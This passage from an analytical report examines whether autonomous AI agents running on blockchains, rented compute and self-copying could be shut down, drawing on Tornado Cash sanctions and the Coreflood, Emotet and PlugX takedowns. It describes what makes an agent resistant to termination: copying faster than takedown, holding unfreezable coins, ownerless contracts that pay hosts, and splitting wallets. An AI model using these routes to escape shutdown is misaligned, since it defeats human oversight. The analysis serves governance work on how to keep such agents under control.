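- *Blockchain*: validators process valid transactions without judging their purpose, and one that refused would break the protocol's rules and pay a penalty.
- *Compute network*: the protocol matches tasks with machines, and hosts cannot see what runs inside a TEE.
- *TEE*: the manufacturer designed the chip so that even the manufacturer has no remote access.
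- *Agent*: the agent makes the decisions, but it is not a legal person, so nobody can sue, fine or imprison it.

Everyone can therefore say that someone else is responsible. Hu and Rong conclude that there may be nobody who can carry out an order to terminate the agent, because of how the system is built rather than because anyone refuses.

The conclusion follows only if the reason given for each layer shows that intervention there is impossible, but only the points about validators and TEE manufacturers concern ability. A cable owner may have good grounds for not answering for what customers send, but it can still disconnect a customer. A host that cannot see what it is hosting can still turn the machine off, though it may have to shut down innocent tenants as well. The agent's lack of legal personality does not affect whether anyone can unplug it.

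Adding layers does not in itself make an agent harder to stop. An agent of the kind Hu and Rong describe needs all six layers at once, and they accept that it remains "vulnerable to failures at any layer". If each layer had a 95 per cent chance of remaining available to the agent for a year, and failures at different layers were unrelated, the chance that all six remained available would be 0.95 to the power of six, or about 74 per cent. Resilience comes from having substitutes within a layer, such as other hosts to rent from. An agent whose only machine loses power stops running even if thousands of validators are still working.

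Hu and Rong's idea of infrastructural hardness allows for much of this, since it is a matter of degree. They list six properties that contribute to it:

- how many machines execute the program, and how widely they are spread;
- whether the agent alone controls its keys and funds;
- whether changing the rules requires broad agreement;
- whether the agent has the resources to continue without any single provider;
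- whether anyone can change the code after release;
- how far past choices limit later changes.

They do not say how to combine these into a single measure. An average would be misleading because an agent could score well on five of them and still depend on one cloud account. Hu and Rong similarly say that an agent on a centralised cloud has low hardness however sophisticated its AI is. A better test is to count, for each thing the agent needs, how many parties would have to act to take it away. The smallest count shows how hard the agent is to stop.

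### "No single party can" and "nobody can"

Hu and Rong define the sovereignty of an agent as the practical absence of unilateral override power, meaning that no single party can end it. They also write of "non-terminable" agents, which suggests the stronger claim that nobody can, even by acting together. If the newsletter agent has copies on three machines with different owners, no single host can stop it, but the three hosts together can. Near the end of the paper, Hu and Rong accept that coordinated action might succeed where individual action fails, and they suggest using agents' dependence on funding and rented computing power as leverage.

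Blockchain communities have acted together before. In 2016 someone exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract on Ethereum, and drained a large part of its money. Most Ethereum participants adopted new software that moved the money to a contract from which investors could withdraw it. A minority kept the old rules, and their version survives as a separate blockchain, Ethereum Classic. In May 2025 validators on Sui, a newer blockchain, refused to process transactions from addresses that held money stolen from the exchange Cetus.

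These cases also show the limits of Hu and Rong's point about penalties. A penalty may deter a lone validator, but the other validators enforce it, so it cannot restrain a large enough majority that has decided to act.

A victim of the newsletter agent would be unlikely to get the same help. Both thefts were large and hurt people whom the network's participants knew or did business with. A manufacturer that had lost two orders would struggle to interest thousands of validators, and if the agent saw them debating, it could move its money to a new address or another blockchain.

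Some stablecoin issuers can act against an agent without anyone else's cooperation. A *stablecoin* is a cryptocurrency whose issuer tries to keep it at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Marino and Juels note that the smart contracts behind some stablecoins let the issuer block an address and freeze or confiscate its balance. Frozen stablecoins are useless to the agent even though, as Qu and colleagues write, nobody can disable its wallet at the protocol level. Bitcoin and ether, Ethereum's own currency, have no issuer that could freeze them.

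Agents have good reason to hold stablecoins, because their prices are steady and new payment systems for agents rely on them, such as x402, which lets websites charge agents in stablecoins. If the newsletter agent keeps a few thousand dollars in a stablecoin whose issuer responds to complaints, the issuer alone can stop it from paying rent. If the agent holds bitcoin instead, the manufacturer would have to find a host or an exchange willing to refuse the money.

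According to Marino and Juels, exchanges and other places where people swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money or goods are also control points. But users can choose exchanges that barely check identities, or use services that mix many people's funds. Marino and Juels also point out that stablecoins remain popular with money launderers, which suggests that freezing has limits. An agent that earns cryptocurrency and uses it to pay for computing power may never need an exchange.

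### Harm that outlasts the agent

Some of the harm may continue even after an agent is successfully shut down. Marino and Juels give the example of an agent whose operator tells it to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit. The agent writes a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme, and the contract may keep running without the agent. Marino and Juels identify autonomy, anonymity and automaticity as three sources of harm in giving agents access to cryptocurrency.

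By *autonomy* they mean that no bank can halt or reverse what the agent does on the blockchain. They cite an agent called Lobstar Wilde that intended to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. A bank can often reverse a mistaken transfer, but a blockchain has no equivalent institution to ask. In the pyramid scheme, the contract may keep taking money from new victims after someone has switched off the agent that wrote it.

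*Anonymity* arises because blockchain addresses derive from keys, not names. Investigators may be unable to trace the pyramid scheme to the agent, or even to tell that an agent created it. Every party in the table must identify its target before it can act, and an agent that trades quietly to build up funds looks much like any other trader.

*Automaticity* means a smart contract pays out as soon as its conditions are met. People can therefore work for an agent without trusting it or knowing what it is. In Marino and Juels's most extreme example, the agent bets on the deaths of politicians and then publishes a contract offering a reward for killing them. People could still take up the offer long after the agent had ceased to exist.

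Marino and Juels call these sources of harm categorically new, and they discuss the objection that they are familiar blockchain problems with an AI in control. They reply that agents have features of their own, including the ability to operate at large scale and a tendency to make mistakes or pursue goals their makers did not intend. The objection seems right about stopping a harmful contract, since the contract is equally hard to remove whoever wrote it. But an agent changes how many such contracts one careless operator can produce, and if the agent is still running, catching the operator may not prevent more.

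They also accept that blockchains are less rigid in practice than in theory. Besides stablecoin controls, they mention that Ethereum has been rolled back at least once and that some smart contracts have "escape hatches" that let someone intervene.

### The No-Off Problem

The newsletter agent uses a model that somebody trained and published, but future agents might use models that belong to a large group from the start. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, December 2024) describes a scheme in which many people contribute computing power to train one model and receive ownership shares in proportion to their contributions. These shares are credentials that let the holder use the model or sell access to it.

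The network would split the weights among its participants and store spare copies of each part. No participant or group of participants should be able to assemble a usable copy for less than the cost of training the model again. This requirement is commercial, because anyone who could extract the weights could run the model more cheaply in a data centre, and the credentials would lose their value.

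Long's "No-Off Problem" is that no single party can halt a model trained across a network so that nobody can extract it. Participants acting together could halt it, because the model needs its network and would stop working if everyone with a copy of one essential part withdrew. In this respect it would be more fragile than an ordinary open-weight model, which survives as long as anyone keeps a copy. But those participants earn money from the model, so they would be destroying their own property by withdrawing.

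Long argues that the scheme could attract far more computing power than any company has. He compares the 350,000 H100 chips that Meta planned to have bought by the end of 2024, which would draw about 0.24 gigawatts, with the Bitcoin network, which drew an average of about 17 gigawatts in 2022. The Bitcoin figure is roughly 70 times as high. The comparison shows how much hardware people will assemble when a protocol pays them, but not how much could train a language model, because Bitcoin's specialised mining machines cannot.

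When Long wrote, no system had combined everything the scheme needs at 100 billion parameters or more. Hu and Rong's May 2026 paper lists two later advances in collective training. INTELLECT-2 trained a 32-billion-parameter model on a worldwide network that anyone could join, and Covenant-72B trained a 72-billion-parameter model among strangers over the public internet. These projects show that strangers can train a sizeable model together, but keeping its weights inside the network is a separate problem.

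Long concludes that the approach would reduce the overall risk from advanced AI, because it is more transparent, spreads decisions among more people and gives more people access. He works at Pluralis Research, which is developing the approach. Shared control may well limit the power of a few large companies, but it does not provide an off switch. It would be hard to win a vote to shut down a harmful model that made money for thousands of people.

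### The race between copying and takedown

An agent that runs ordinary software on ordinary machines can become hard to stop by copying itself. Qu and colleagues' condition for survival compares how fast new copies start with how fast people remove them. A simple birth-death model, of the kind biologists use for small populations, shows what this condition implies for an agent that starts with only a few copies.

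Suppose that each running copy creates another at an average rate of $\lambda$ per day, that hosts remove each copy at an average rate of $\mu$ per day, and that what happens to one copy has no effect on the others. Let $q$ be the probability that a lineage starting from one copy eventually dies out. The next event is either a takedown, which ends the lineage, or a copying, which leaves two copies whose lineages must both die out. So:

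$$q = \frac{\mu}{\lambda+\mu} + \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\mu}\,q^2$$

This equation has two solutions, $q = 1$ and $q = \mu/\lambda$. If takedown is at least as fast as copying, the lineage is certain to die out, although that may take a long time when the rates are close. If copying is faster, the probability is $\mu/\lambda$. For an agent that starts with $n$ copies, all $n$ lineages have to die out:

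$$P(\text{extinction}) = \left(\frac{\mu}{\lambda}\right)^n$$

As an illustration, suppose hosts remove each copy of an agent at a rate of 0.2 a day, so that a copy lasts five days on average, and each copy makes new ones at a rate of 0.3 a day. An agent with one copy then has a 67 per cent chance of dying out, even though it copies itself faster than hosts remove it. The chance falls to 13 per cent with five copies and below 2 per cent with ten.

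Early action therefore matters a lot. In this example, more than half of the lineages that start from one copy die out within ten days, because a single takedown can end them. With five copies, raising the takedown rate from 0.2 to 0.25 a day increases the chance of extinction from 13 to 40 per cent, but only a rate of 0.3 or more makes extinction certain.

The model assumes that the copies share nothing that could fail, which is rarely true. They may all call the same commercial AI model or pay rent from one wallet. The developer can empty that wallet, and a stablecoin issuer may be able to freeze it.

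Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the issuer freezes the shared wallet, and that a freeze stops all the copies because they can't pay rent. For five copies, the chance of extinction rises from 13 to 57 per cent. For a hundred copies, it is at least 50 per cent, compared with practically zero in the original model. In reality, the copies would run until their leases expired, and some might earn enough in that time to open new wallets. A freeze would therefore work best against agents that rent from week to week.

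An average takedown rate conceals differences between hosts that can let a lineage of copies survive. Most hosts may respond to complaints within a day, but a copy on a host that ignores every complaint could survive indefinitely and replace the copies that other hosts remove. To end the lineage, somebody would have to disconnect the uncooperative host or stop the agent's money from reaching it.

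### Measures that would reach everywhere at once

If an agent had spread around the world and removing copies one at a time had failed, a government might consider measures that affect every copy at once. Vermeer (2025) examined three such measures for RAND, an American research organisation, in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. He assumed an AI that posed an imminent and catastrophic threat to humanity or to the continuity of the US government, and chose options that the United States could in theory carry out alone and at short notice.

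The most drastic option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. The United States would explode nuclear warheads high above the Earth, and the pulses would induce damaging voltages in electronics below. A peak field of 50,000 volts per metre would induce about 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, enough to destroy some small components.

Buildings would weaken the effect considerably. A windowless metal-sided building would reduce the field tenfold, and the large data centres an attacker would most want to hit might have better shielding than ordinary buildings. A single explosion would also produce more than three-quarters of the peak field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The attacker would have to stagger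 them, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one.

The attack would also do enormous harm to people and could wreck electricity grids. It would make sense only if it damaged the AI more than it damaged humanity's ability to fight back. Other nuclear powers might mistake it for a first strike and retaliate.

Shutting down the global internet would do less physical damage. A government could try to corrupt the routing system that directs traffic, disrupt the domain name system that translates web addresses into numerical ones, or physically disconnect key equipment. Vermeer expects this could slow the AI's spread and make it harder for copies to coordinate. But the internet has so many alternative routes that a complete shutdown is unlikely, and even a partial one would severely disrupt essential services. Any copies that could work offline would also keep running.

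His last option is to release specialised AI programs, which he calls "digital vermin" or "hunter/killer AI", against the rogue one. This would be more targeted than a pulse or a shutdown, but it remains speculative, and people might lose control of these programs as well.

Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable, that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing such a crisis matters most. Governments would also need to know what they were responding to. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and a key need was to work out who or what was behind the attack.

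Vermeer was writing about options with global reach, so he left out more local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres or separating parts of a network. He says these are probably critical to any overall strategy. They would be enough to stop a newsletter agent with one machine and a few thousand dollars, if someone could find the machine.

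## What happened when governments acted against a program that nobody could switch off?

The best-documented attempt to stop such a program targeted Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. It was not an AI system, but followed fixed rules whenever someone sent it money. But the United States and the Netherlands used sanctions, arrests and a prison sentence against it and its makers, and because it runs on public blockchains, researchers could count how many people used it before and after these actions.

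### How Tornado Cash worked

Anyone can look up every payment to or from an Ethereum address. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gives the example of someone who wants to hide a contribution to a surprise party from the guest of honour. A thief who wants to spend stolen coins also needs to hide where they came from.

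Tornado Cash consisted of smart contracts that each held a pool of equal deposits. On Ethereum, the pools took deposits of 0.1, 1, 10 or 100 ether. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) describes how a user deposits and withdraws, for example, 1 ether. The user's computer picks a random secret and computes a "commitment" from it, a code that does not reveal the secret. The user sends the contract 1 ether and the commitment, which the contract adds to a public list. To withdraw, the user sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the user knows the secret behind a commitment not yet used for a withdrawal, without showing which one. The contract checks the proof and pays 1 ether to any address the user names.

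Outsiders can see both the deposit and the withdrawal but cannot match them. If 1,000 people each have 1 ether in the pool, the chance that a given withdrawal belongs to a particular one of them is 1 in 1,000. If only one person has money in the pool, there is no privacy.

The network fee could still expose a user, because a new address has no ether to pay it and sending some from the user's old address would link the two. To avoid this, an outside operator called a relayer could submit the withdrawal, pay the fee and keep a small share, such as 0.02 of the 1 ether.

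After 2020 nobody, including the developers, could change the pools without changing Ethereum itself. But people still had to host and update the website through which users made deposits, and other people ran the relayers. Holders of the TORN token could propose and vote on changes to the project. An attacker seized control of those votes in May 2023 but gained no power over the pools.

US prosecutors say that Tornado Cash co-founder Roman Storm deployed, maintained and updated the service and collected millions in fees, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court*. Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* reports that they also pointed to payments for a cloud service that Tornado Cash used. The business around the pools therefore had at least one conventional supplier, the cloud provider, although the pools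 themselves needed only Ethereum.

### The sanctions and the withdrawal of intermediaries

In early 2022, hackers from North Korea's Lazarus Group stole more than $600 million in cryptocurrency from Ronin, a blockchain project. They sent stolen tokens through Tornado Cash, according to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog. On 8 August 2022, the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, added Tornado Cash to its list of blocked persons, along with the addresses of its website, pools and relayer service. Americans could no longer legally deal with any of them. Brownworth and colleagues call this the first time anyone had sanctioned a smart contract of this kind.

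The Treasury could not delete the contracts, but many companies stopped helping people reach them. The main websites went offline, and some exchanges blocked transactions involving the listed addresses. Cristodaro and colleagues report that major wallet programs disabled access to Tornado Cash or displayed warnings, and that some services that pass users' requests to a blockchain refused to carry requests for it. Prominent developers and auditors publicly distanced themselves from Tornado Cash.

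Ethereum itself kept processing Tornado Cash transactions. Specialists called builders usually assemble transactions into blocks, and a validator then chooses which block to add. Brownworth and colleagues studied 12 of the largest builders, who produced about 79 per cent of blocks. The share of blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions generally rose after the sanctions. These blocks carried lower fees than others, so the researchers concluded that the builders who kept including the transactions were acting on principle rather than for money. Earlier research they cite found that the sanctions delayed transactions by only seconds.

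This cooperation depended on a small number of builders. After a US judge upheld the sanctions in August 2023, several large builders began excluding Tornado Cash transactions from their blocks. Two builders then produced more than half of the blocks that still included such transactions.

Some validators accepted only blocks without Tornado Cash transactions throughout the study, which ran to December 2023. They could do this by choosing blocks from builders who left those transactions out, which is further evidence against Hu and Rong's claim that refusing transactions brings a penalty. Other validators continued to accept these transactions.

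### The Van Loon ruling and the end of the sanctions

Six Ethereum users sued the Treasury a month after it announced the sanctions. They lost in August 2023 but won on appeal in November 2024, in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the US government block property in which a foreign person has an interest, so the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to decide whether a smart contract that nobody can change counts as property.

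Bitcoinist's *Tornado Cash Legal Fight* reports a court ruling that OFAC had overstepped its authority by sanctioning decentralised contracts rather than a legal entity. Basis Desk's *Smart Contracts, Privacy Tools and Sanctions Law Explained* (2026) limits the holding to unchangeable contracts with no admin key, which is a private key that gives its holder special powers over a contract, such as changing or pausing it. The guide is AI-generated and so a weak source for the details.

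Owners can normally keep other people from using what they own. Tornado Cash's founders had no such power over the pools, which was also why they could not switch them off. The ruling therefore gives developers a reason to give up all control, since the holding would not cover a contract with an admin key. It does not make the people around a contract immune, because a web server or a relayer's earnings still have an owner.

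The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025, more than two and a half years after sanctioning it.

### The prosecutions of Pertsev and Storm

Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev, another of the three founders, in August 2022, the same month as the sanctions. In May 2024, a Dutch district court sentenced him to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. The court found that he had developed and maintained a tool through which people laundered more than $2 billion, according to the Dutch judiciary's notice, *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (Rechtspraak, 2024). The judges stressed that the tool did nothing to hinder people with criminal money.

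Pertsev appealed within days, according to CoinDesk's *Tornado Cash Developer Alexey Pertsev Appeals Guilty Verdict* (2024). The DeFi Education Fund, an industry advocacy group, later wrote in an undated article that the court had not yet announced a hearing date. No judgment on the appeal has been confirmed.

US authorities arrested Storm in August 2023 and charged him with conspiring to launder money, operate an unlicensed money transmitting business and violate sanctions. Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* explains that the sanctions charge concerned the claim that he kept operating Tornado Cash after the Treasury had sanctioned it. In August 2025 a jury convicted him on the licensing charge, which carries up to five years in prison, but could not agree on the other two.

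Storm asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to acquit him for lack of evidence, and prosecutors asked for an October 2026 retrial on the two undecided charges. As of the last confirmed update, in April 2026, Failla had heard arguments on his request but had not ruled, and Storm was free on $2 million bail.

At that hearing Failla asked a prosecutor whether creating Tornado Cash was in itself a crime. The prosecutor said it was not, but suggested that maintaining it could be. The defence argued that knowing criminals use a program does not prove intent to help them. Prosecutors replied that Storm had done far more than write code, and that he himself had described the safeguards he adopted against criminal use as easy to bypass.

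The Justice Department official Matthew Galeotti said that writing code without malicious intent is not a crime, and that the department would stop authorising new prosecutions over truly decentralised protocols that only automate transactions between users. Sixty-six organisations, including the exchange Coinbase, have asked the government to drop Storm's case.

Prosecutors in both countries relied heavily on what the founders kept doing around the unchangeable pools. They would have less conduct of that kind to cite against a developer who launched an agent and never touched it again.

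### What two studies measured

Both studies counted deposits and withdrawals recorded on the blockchain and compared the periods before and after August 2022.

| | Brownworth and colleagues | Cristodaro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2020 to December 2023 | January 2020 to June 2025 |
| Blockchains | Ethereum | Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon |
| Transactions | Weekly average down 72 per cent | Down more than 90 per cent within a month |
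| New users | Large and lasting fall | Down more than 90 per cent within four weeks |
| Money in the Ethereum pools | Above earlier levels in every pool but the largest | Down by more than two-thirds within 18 months |
| After the delisting | Outside the period | No recovery by June 2025 |

Brownworth and colleagues found that average weekly deposits fell from about 1,184 to 307, and withdrawals from about 1,093 to 341. They did not expect either figure to reach zero, because most US sanctions do not bind foreigners outside the United States. TORN, the project's token, lost about 60 per cent of its market value within days.

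Cristodaro and colleagues give a much higher starting point for Ethereum, an average of more than 3,800 deposits a week. That figure is inconsistent with their own totals if it covers the whole period before the sanctions. They count 201,751 deposits in the Ethereum pools from launch to June 2025. At 3,800 a week, users would have reached that number in about 53 weeks, but Tornado Cash had been running for more than two and a half years when the sanctions began. The higher figure may describe a busy period, in which case the 90 per cent fall compares a peak with a trough. The 72 per cent fall in the New York Fed study is probably the better estimate for Ethereum.

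The studies also disagree about how much money stayed in the pools. Every deposit and withdrawal in a pool has the same size, so the remaining balance $B$ follows from the number of each. If $d_i$ is the deposit size in pool $i$, and $D_i$ and $W_i$ are the numbers of deposits and withdrawals, then:

$$B = \sum_i d_i\,(D_i - W_i)$$

With the counts that Cristodaro and colleagues report for June 2025, this gives:

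$$0.1 \times 4{,}139 + 1 \times 2{,}944 + 10 \times 1{,}531 + 100 \times 1{,}294 \approx 148{,}000 \text{ ether}$$

Cristodaro and colleagues write that the Ethereum pools held more than 200,000 ether before the sanctions, lost over two-thirds of it within 18 months and kept shrinking, which would leave less than 67,000 ether. The counts imply more than twice as much. That fits better with the finding by Brownworth and colleagues that balances dropped at first and rebounded in 2023. Cristodaro and colleagues also mention a partial recovery in their abstract, but the body of their paper reports none. Most likely, far fewer people used the mixer, but those who did left a lot of money in it.

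Neither study can show that the sanctions alone caused the fall. Police arrested Pertsev in the same month, so the fall in the weekly figures could reflect fear of sanctions, fear of arrest, or both. Cristodaro and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison with a similar, unsanctioned mixer would have been useful. They also had only about three months of data after the delisting, too little to rule out a slow recovery.

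The fall was nearly as steep on BNB Smart Chain and Polygon, which have weaker ties to the United States. Cristodaro and colleagues suggest that large wallet programs apply the same compliance checks on all three blockchains. If so, the checks in one widely used wallet can block its users even on networks that no American company runs.

### Did punishing the developers have any effect?

In *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, Hu and Rong use Tornado Cash as their main example of the incapacitation gap. They write that punishment, sanction and imprisonment had "no causal purchase on the running code", which is correct if it means that the contracts stayed online unchanged.

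Hu and Rong conclude that deterrence failed because neither the threat of prison nor actual imprisonment changed how the protocol operated. But deterrence is aimed at people, and a prison sentence might frighten users, relayers, website hosts and anyone thinking of building another mixer. Hu and Rong accept that transactions fell sharply because intermediaries complied with the sanctions, which suggests that many people did respond to a legal threat.

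Pertsev's sentence is also a poor test of how punishment affects the use of a mixer. The court imposed it in May 2024, 21 months after use collapsed, when most of the users who were going to leave had already left. His arrest came early enough that it could have affected use, but nobody can isolate its effect.

There is some evidence that the prosecution worried other developers. At a panel reported by the DeFi Education Fund, André Omietanski, general counsel of the blockchain company Aztec Labs, predicted that ambitious developers would avoid the Netherlands and the rest of the European Union. His company has an interest in lighter rules, and developers who move abroad can keep building. But if he is right, the punishment had an effect well beyond Pertsev, though perhaps not the effect the Dutch court wanted.

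### Existence, use and harm

The campaign against Tornado Cash completely failed to remove the program, but it reduced the program's use for years. The evidence that it reduced money laundering, the Treasury's stated concern, is much weaker.

A drop in transactions does not necessarily mean a proportional drop in laundering. Lawful users had good reason to stop, while people hiding stolen money were already breaking the law and had little more to lose by ignoring sanctions. Those who left may therefore have been mostly lawful users, who were of least concern to the Treasury.

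But launderers need lawful users for cover, and they need a pool that takes large deposits to move large sums. Hiding 10,000 ether takes 100 deposits in the 100-ether pool but 10,000 in the 1-ether pool. Brownworth and colleagues found that the 100-ether pool was the only one whose balance did not recover, and that deposits into it fell by an average of 16,300 ether a week. This probably made Tornado Cash less useful for the biggest thefts. But 1,294 deposits remained in that pool in June 2025. If each belonged to a different person and nobody had been careless, a thief could still hide among more than a thousand others.

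The harm can also move elsewhere. On 29 October 2026, thieves stole $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance. US authorities blamed North Korea, which denied it. *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul*, a Reuters report by Howcroft, describes how the launderers used THORChain, a self-described decentralised exchange, and a service that merges many people's bitcoin payments into one transaction. Analysts estimated that more than $600 million had passed through THORChain, though this figure may count some money more than once. They estimated that another $342 million had passed through the merging service. Reuters could not reach the person who coordinates most of the merging, who uses the name Kruw.

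THORChain co-founder Chad Barraford argued that criminals would find another service if his shut down. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the Binance thieves did have other services they could use. He has also said that the protocol cannot block individual transactions. Mint's *The shadowy crypto services helping the Binance hackers launder stolen billions* quotes a former FBI analyst, Nick Carlsen, who calls such services "highly centralized" despite their claims of decentralisation. If Carlsen is right, THORChain's operators have more power to intervene than Barraford admits.

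Token issuers froze about $2.85 billion, or 45 per cent, of the stolen money without shutting down any laundering service. This may have reduced harm more than driving the thieves from one service to another.

### What carries over to an AI agent

Tornado Cash has no running costs of its own, because whoever makes a transaction pays the network's fee. An AI agent on a rented machine has to keep paying its bills, so it may stop running if it loses customers.

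The agent in the earlier break-even example earned $28.57 a day and spent $24 on its model. If its income fell by 72 per cent, as Tornado Cash transactions did, it would earn $8 a day and lose at least $16. With $3,000 in reserve, it would run out of money in about six months. An agent that pays for itself depends on customers instead of a sponsor, so it can still lose its funding, although Hu and Rong argue that withdrawing funds is no longer effective against such an agent.

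Other features of an agent make it a harder target than the mixer. The pools had fixed addresses, so a wallet company could check a short public list. An agent can open new wallets in minutes, and the Binance thieves split their money among more than 10,000 wallets. The mixer couldn't look for another website when its main one closed, but an agent that lost its host might look for another. It might not find one, just as the agent sami had little success replacing its lost income.

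A mixer also becomes less private as people leave, which gives the remaining users another reason to go. Few kinds of agent have this weakness. The newsletter agent's false claim about the manufacturer, for example, would do the same damage even if every subscriber cancelled the next day. A government would therefore achieve little by frightening the agent's readers, and would do better to put pressure on the suppliers the agent depends on.

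The Van Loon ruling would probably protect little of the newsletter agent, because a host owns the machine and the coins in the wallet can be owned, even if it is unclear who owns them. The ruling's reasoning would apply more directly to an unchangeable smart contract that formed part of an agent.

Someone could build an AI agent with no custodian by putting its money in a contract that has no admin key and pays any host that proves it is running the agent's software. If one machine were switched off, the offer would remain open to other hosts, and the contract's author could not withdraw it even under a court order. The agent would still need someone to supply a machine. After the action against the mixer Tornado Cash, many companies refused to help run it, but two block builders were enough to keep much of its traffic moving.

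## Who has the legal authority to interrupt software on other people's machines?

A host that supplies a machine to an ownerless agent usually has both the legal right and the physical ability to stop the agent. The owner of a computer may generally switch it off without a court order or a reason. Anyone else needs the owner's permission or a specific legal power, because most countries make it a crime to enter or alter another person's computer without authorisation, even to do something helpful.

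A host who has rented the machine out may breach a contract by ending the lease early. In many legal systems, a tenant who paid under a false name still has a contract, although the host can often cancel it if the deception mattered. In practice the host runs little risk, because a tenant who wanted to sue would have to appear in court under a real name. On a permissionless compute network, the host mostly stands to lose some income or a deposit.

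The right to switch off a machine does not include a right to the money it controls. A host who copied an agent's private key and emptied its wallet might be stealing from the launcher or the launcher's heirs.

Owners may delete software that got onto their machines without their consent, since there is no contract to break, but they often don't know it is there. Police have dealt with this problem for years in *botnets*, networks of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely, and *worms*, programs that copy themselves from one machine to another. The software involved was much simpler than AI agents, but stopping it meant interfering with thousands of computers whose owners had done nothing wrong.

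### Coreflood

The Coreflood botnet recorded what people typed, including their banking passwords. It had infected more than two million computers over nearly a decade, according to the US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet*. In April 2011 the department filed a civil complaint accusing 13 unidentified "John Doe" defendants of fraud and illegal interception. It also obtained warrants for five control servers and 29 domain names, and a temporary restraining order that covered the infected computers.

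The restraining order was necessary because Coreflood regularly contacted a control server for instructions from each infected computer and kept stealing data if it got no response. The government therefore replaced the servers it had seized with substitutes that sent a command to stop. The command worked only until the computer restarted, when Coreflood contacted the server and received the command again.

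Owners could opt out of the stop command, but the FBI asked for written consent before deleting anything. Krebs on Security (2011) reported that 24 victims, evidently large organisations, consented, and that the FBI sent about 19,000 uninstall commands to their computers. None of the 24 reported any harm.

Within ten days, signals from infected computers had fallen by nearly 90 per cent in the United States and by more than 75 per cent elsewhere, according to the US Department of Justice's *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011). The substitute servers sent the stop command only to American computers, so something else probably caused most of the fall. With its servers and domains gone, Coreflood could no longer update itself, and antivirus companies caught up with it. The department did not know how many computers remained infected because it had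 chosen not to collect data identifying individual machines.

The tactic worried some security experts. Chris Palmer of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said in iTnews' *Coreflood takedown may lead to trouble* that using the criminals' own code was dangerous because the criminals could have changed the stop command to delete victims' files. HD Moore, a security researcher, feared the government might one day use the method against political speech. Gary Warner, a computer forensics researcher who worked with investigators, replied that experts had tested the procedure thoroughly and that the government had only told a program to stop itself.

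Coreflood was also an easy target. According to Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011), it was an old program that acted on a stop command from any server at the right address, while many newer botnets check that commands come from their controllers.

### Emotet

Emotet spread through spam email and installed other criminals' software on the computers it infected. Investigators identified about 1.6 million infected computers, more than 45,000 of them in the United States, according to the US Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. In January 2021, police outside the United States replaced the malware on servers in their own countries with a file they had written. Infected computers around the world downloaded it as a routine update, and it cut them off from the criminals. The file did not remove other malware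 that Emotet had already installed.

Police acted against the Emotet malware under their own law, on servers in their own territory, but the effects reached computers in many other countries. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) lists eight participating countries, though far more had infected machines.

On April 25, 2021, a file distributed by Germany's federal criminal police, the BKA, removed the Emotet malware from infected computers without requiring their owners' consent. The BKA also recorded the computers' addresses so that internet providers could warn their customers, according to *Emotet reportedly uninstalls itself on April 25, 2021*, on the German technology blog BornCity. The blogger wondered whether the BKA was allowed to distribute such a file but said he was unsure of the law.

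Emotet returned almost ten months after the January operation, The Record reported in *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*. Police had cleaned the victims' computers, but somebody still had the software and wanted to use it.

### PlugX, a worm that nobody was running

The closest precedent for an ownerless system is a variant of PlugX, a spying program that the FBI attributes to Mustang Panda, a group of hackers working for the Chinese government. The variant copied itself from computer to computer through USB drives. Every copy reported to the same internet address, which was written into its code. By September 2023, no server was responding at that address.

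In *Unplugging PlugX* (2024), Félix Aimé and Charles Meslay, researchers at the French security company Sekoia, describe taking over the address for $7. Infected computers immediately began contacting them, at about 1,000 requests a second. Over six months, the researchers received requests from more than 2.5 million addresses in over 170 countries, with 90,000 to 100,000 addresses on a typical day.

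PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself, and Aimé and Meslay found that a single reply from their server could trigger it on any infected computer. That reply would not clean infected USB drives, so the worm could return. They also wrote a program that cleaned any infected drive plugged in at the time, but it moved and deleted files on people's drives, and they considered it very intrusive.

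Sekoia was technically able to clean computers all over the world but left the decision to each country's authorities. A country could choose which networks to clean, and Sekoia would give it access to the system for three months, according to The Record. Choosing by network helped with the problem that a computer in one country may reach the internet through another.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for records of infected networks and 22 expressed interest in removing the PlugX worm, but only ten did so. French prosecutors and police supervised the work. The campaign sent 59,475 replies to 5,539 addresses, a small fraction of those that had contacted the server.

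In the United States, the FBI obtained nine successive warrants, starting in August 2024, to delete the PlugX malware from infected computers. It removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. At least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the malware's server since September 2023, but one computer can use many addresses, so these numbers do not give a success rate.

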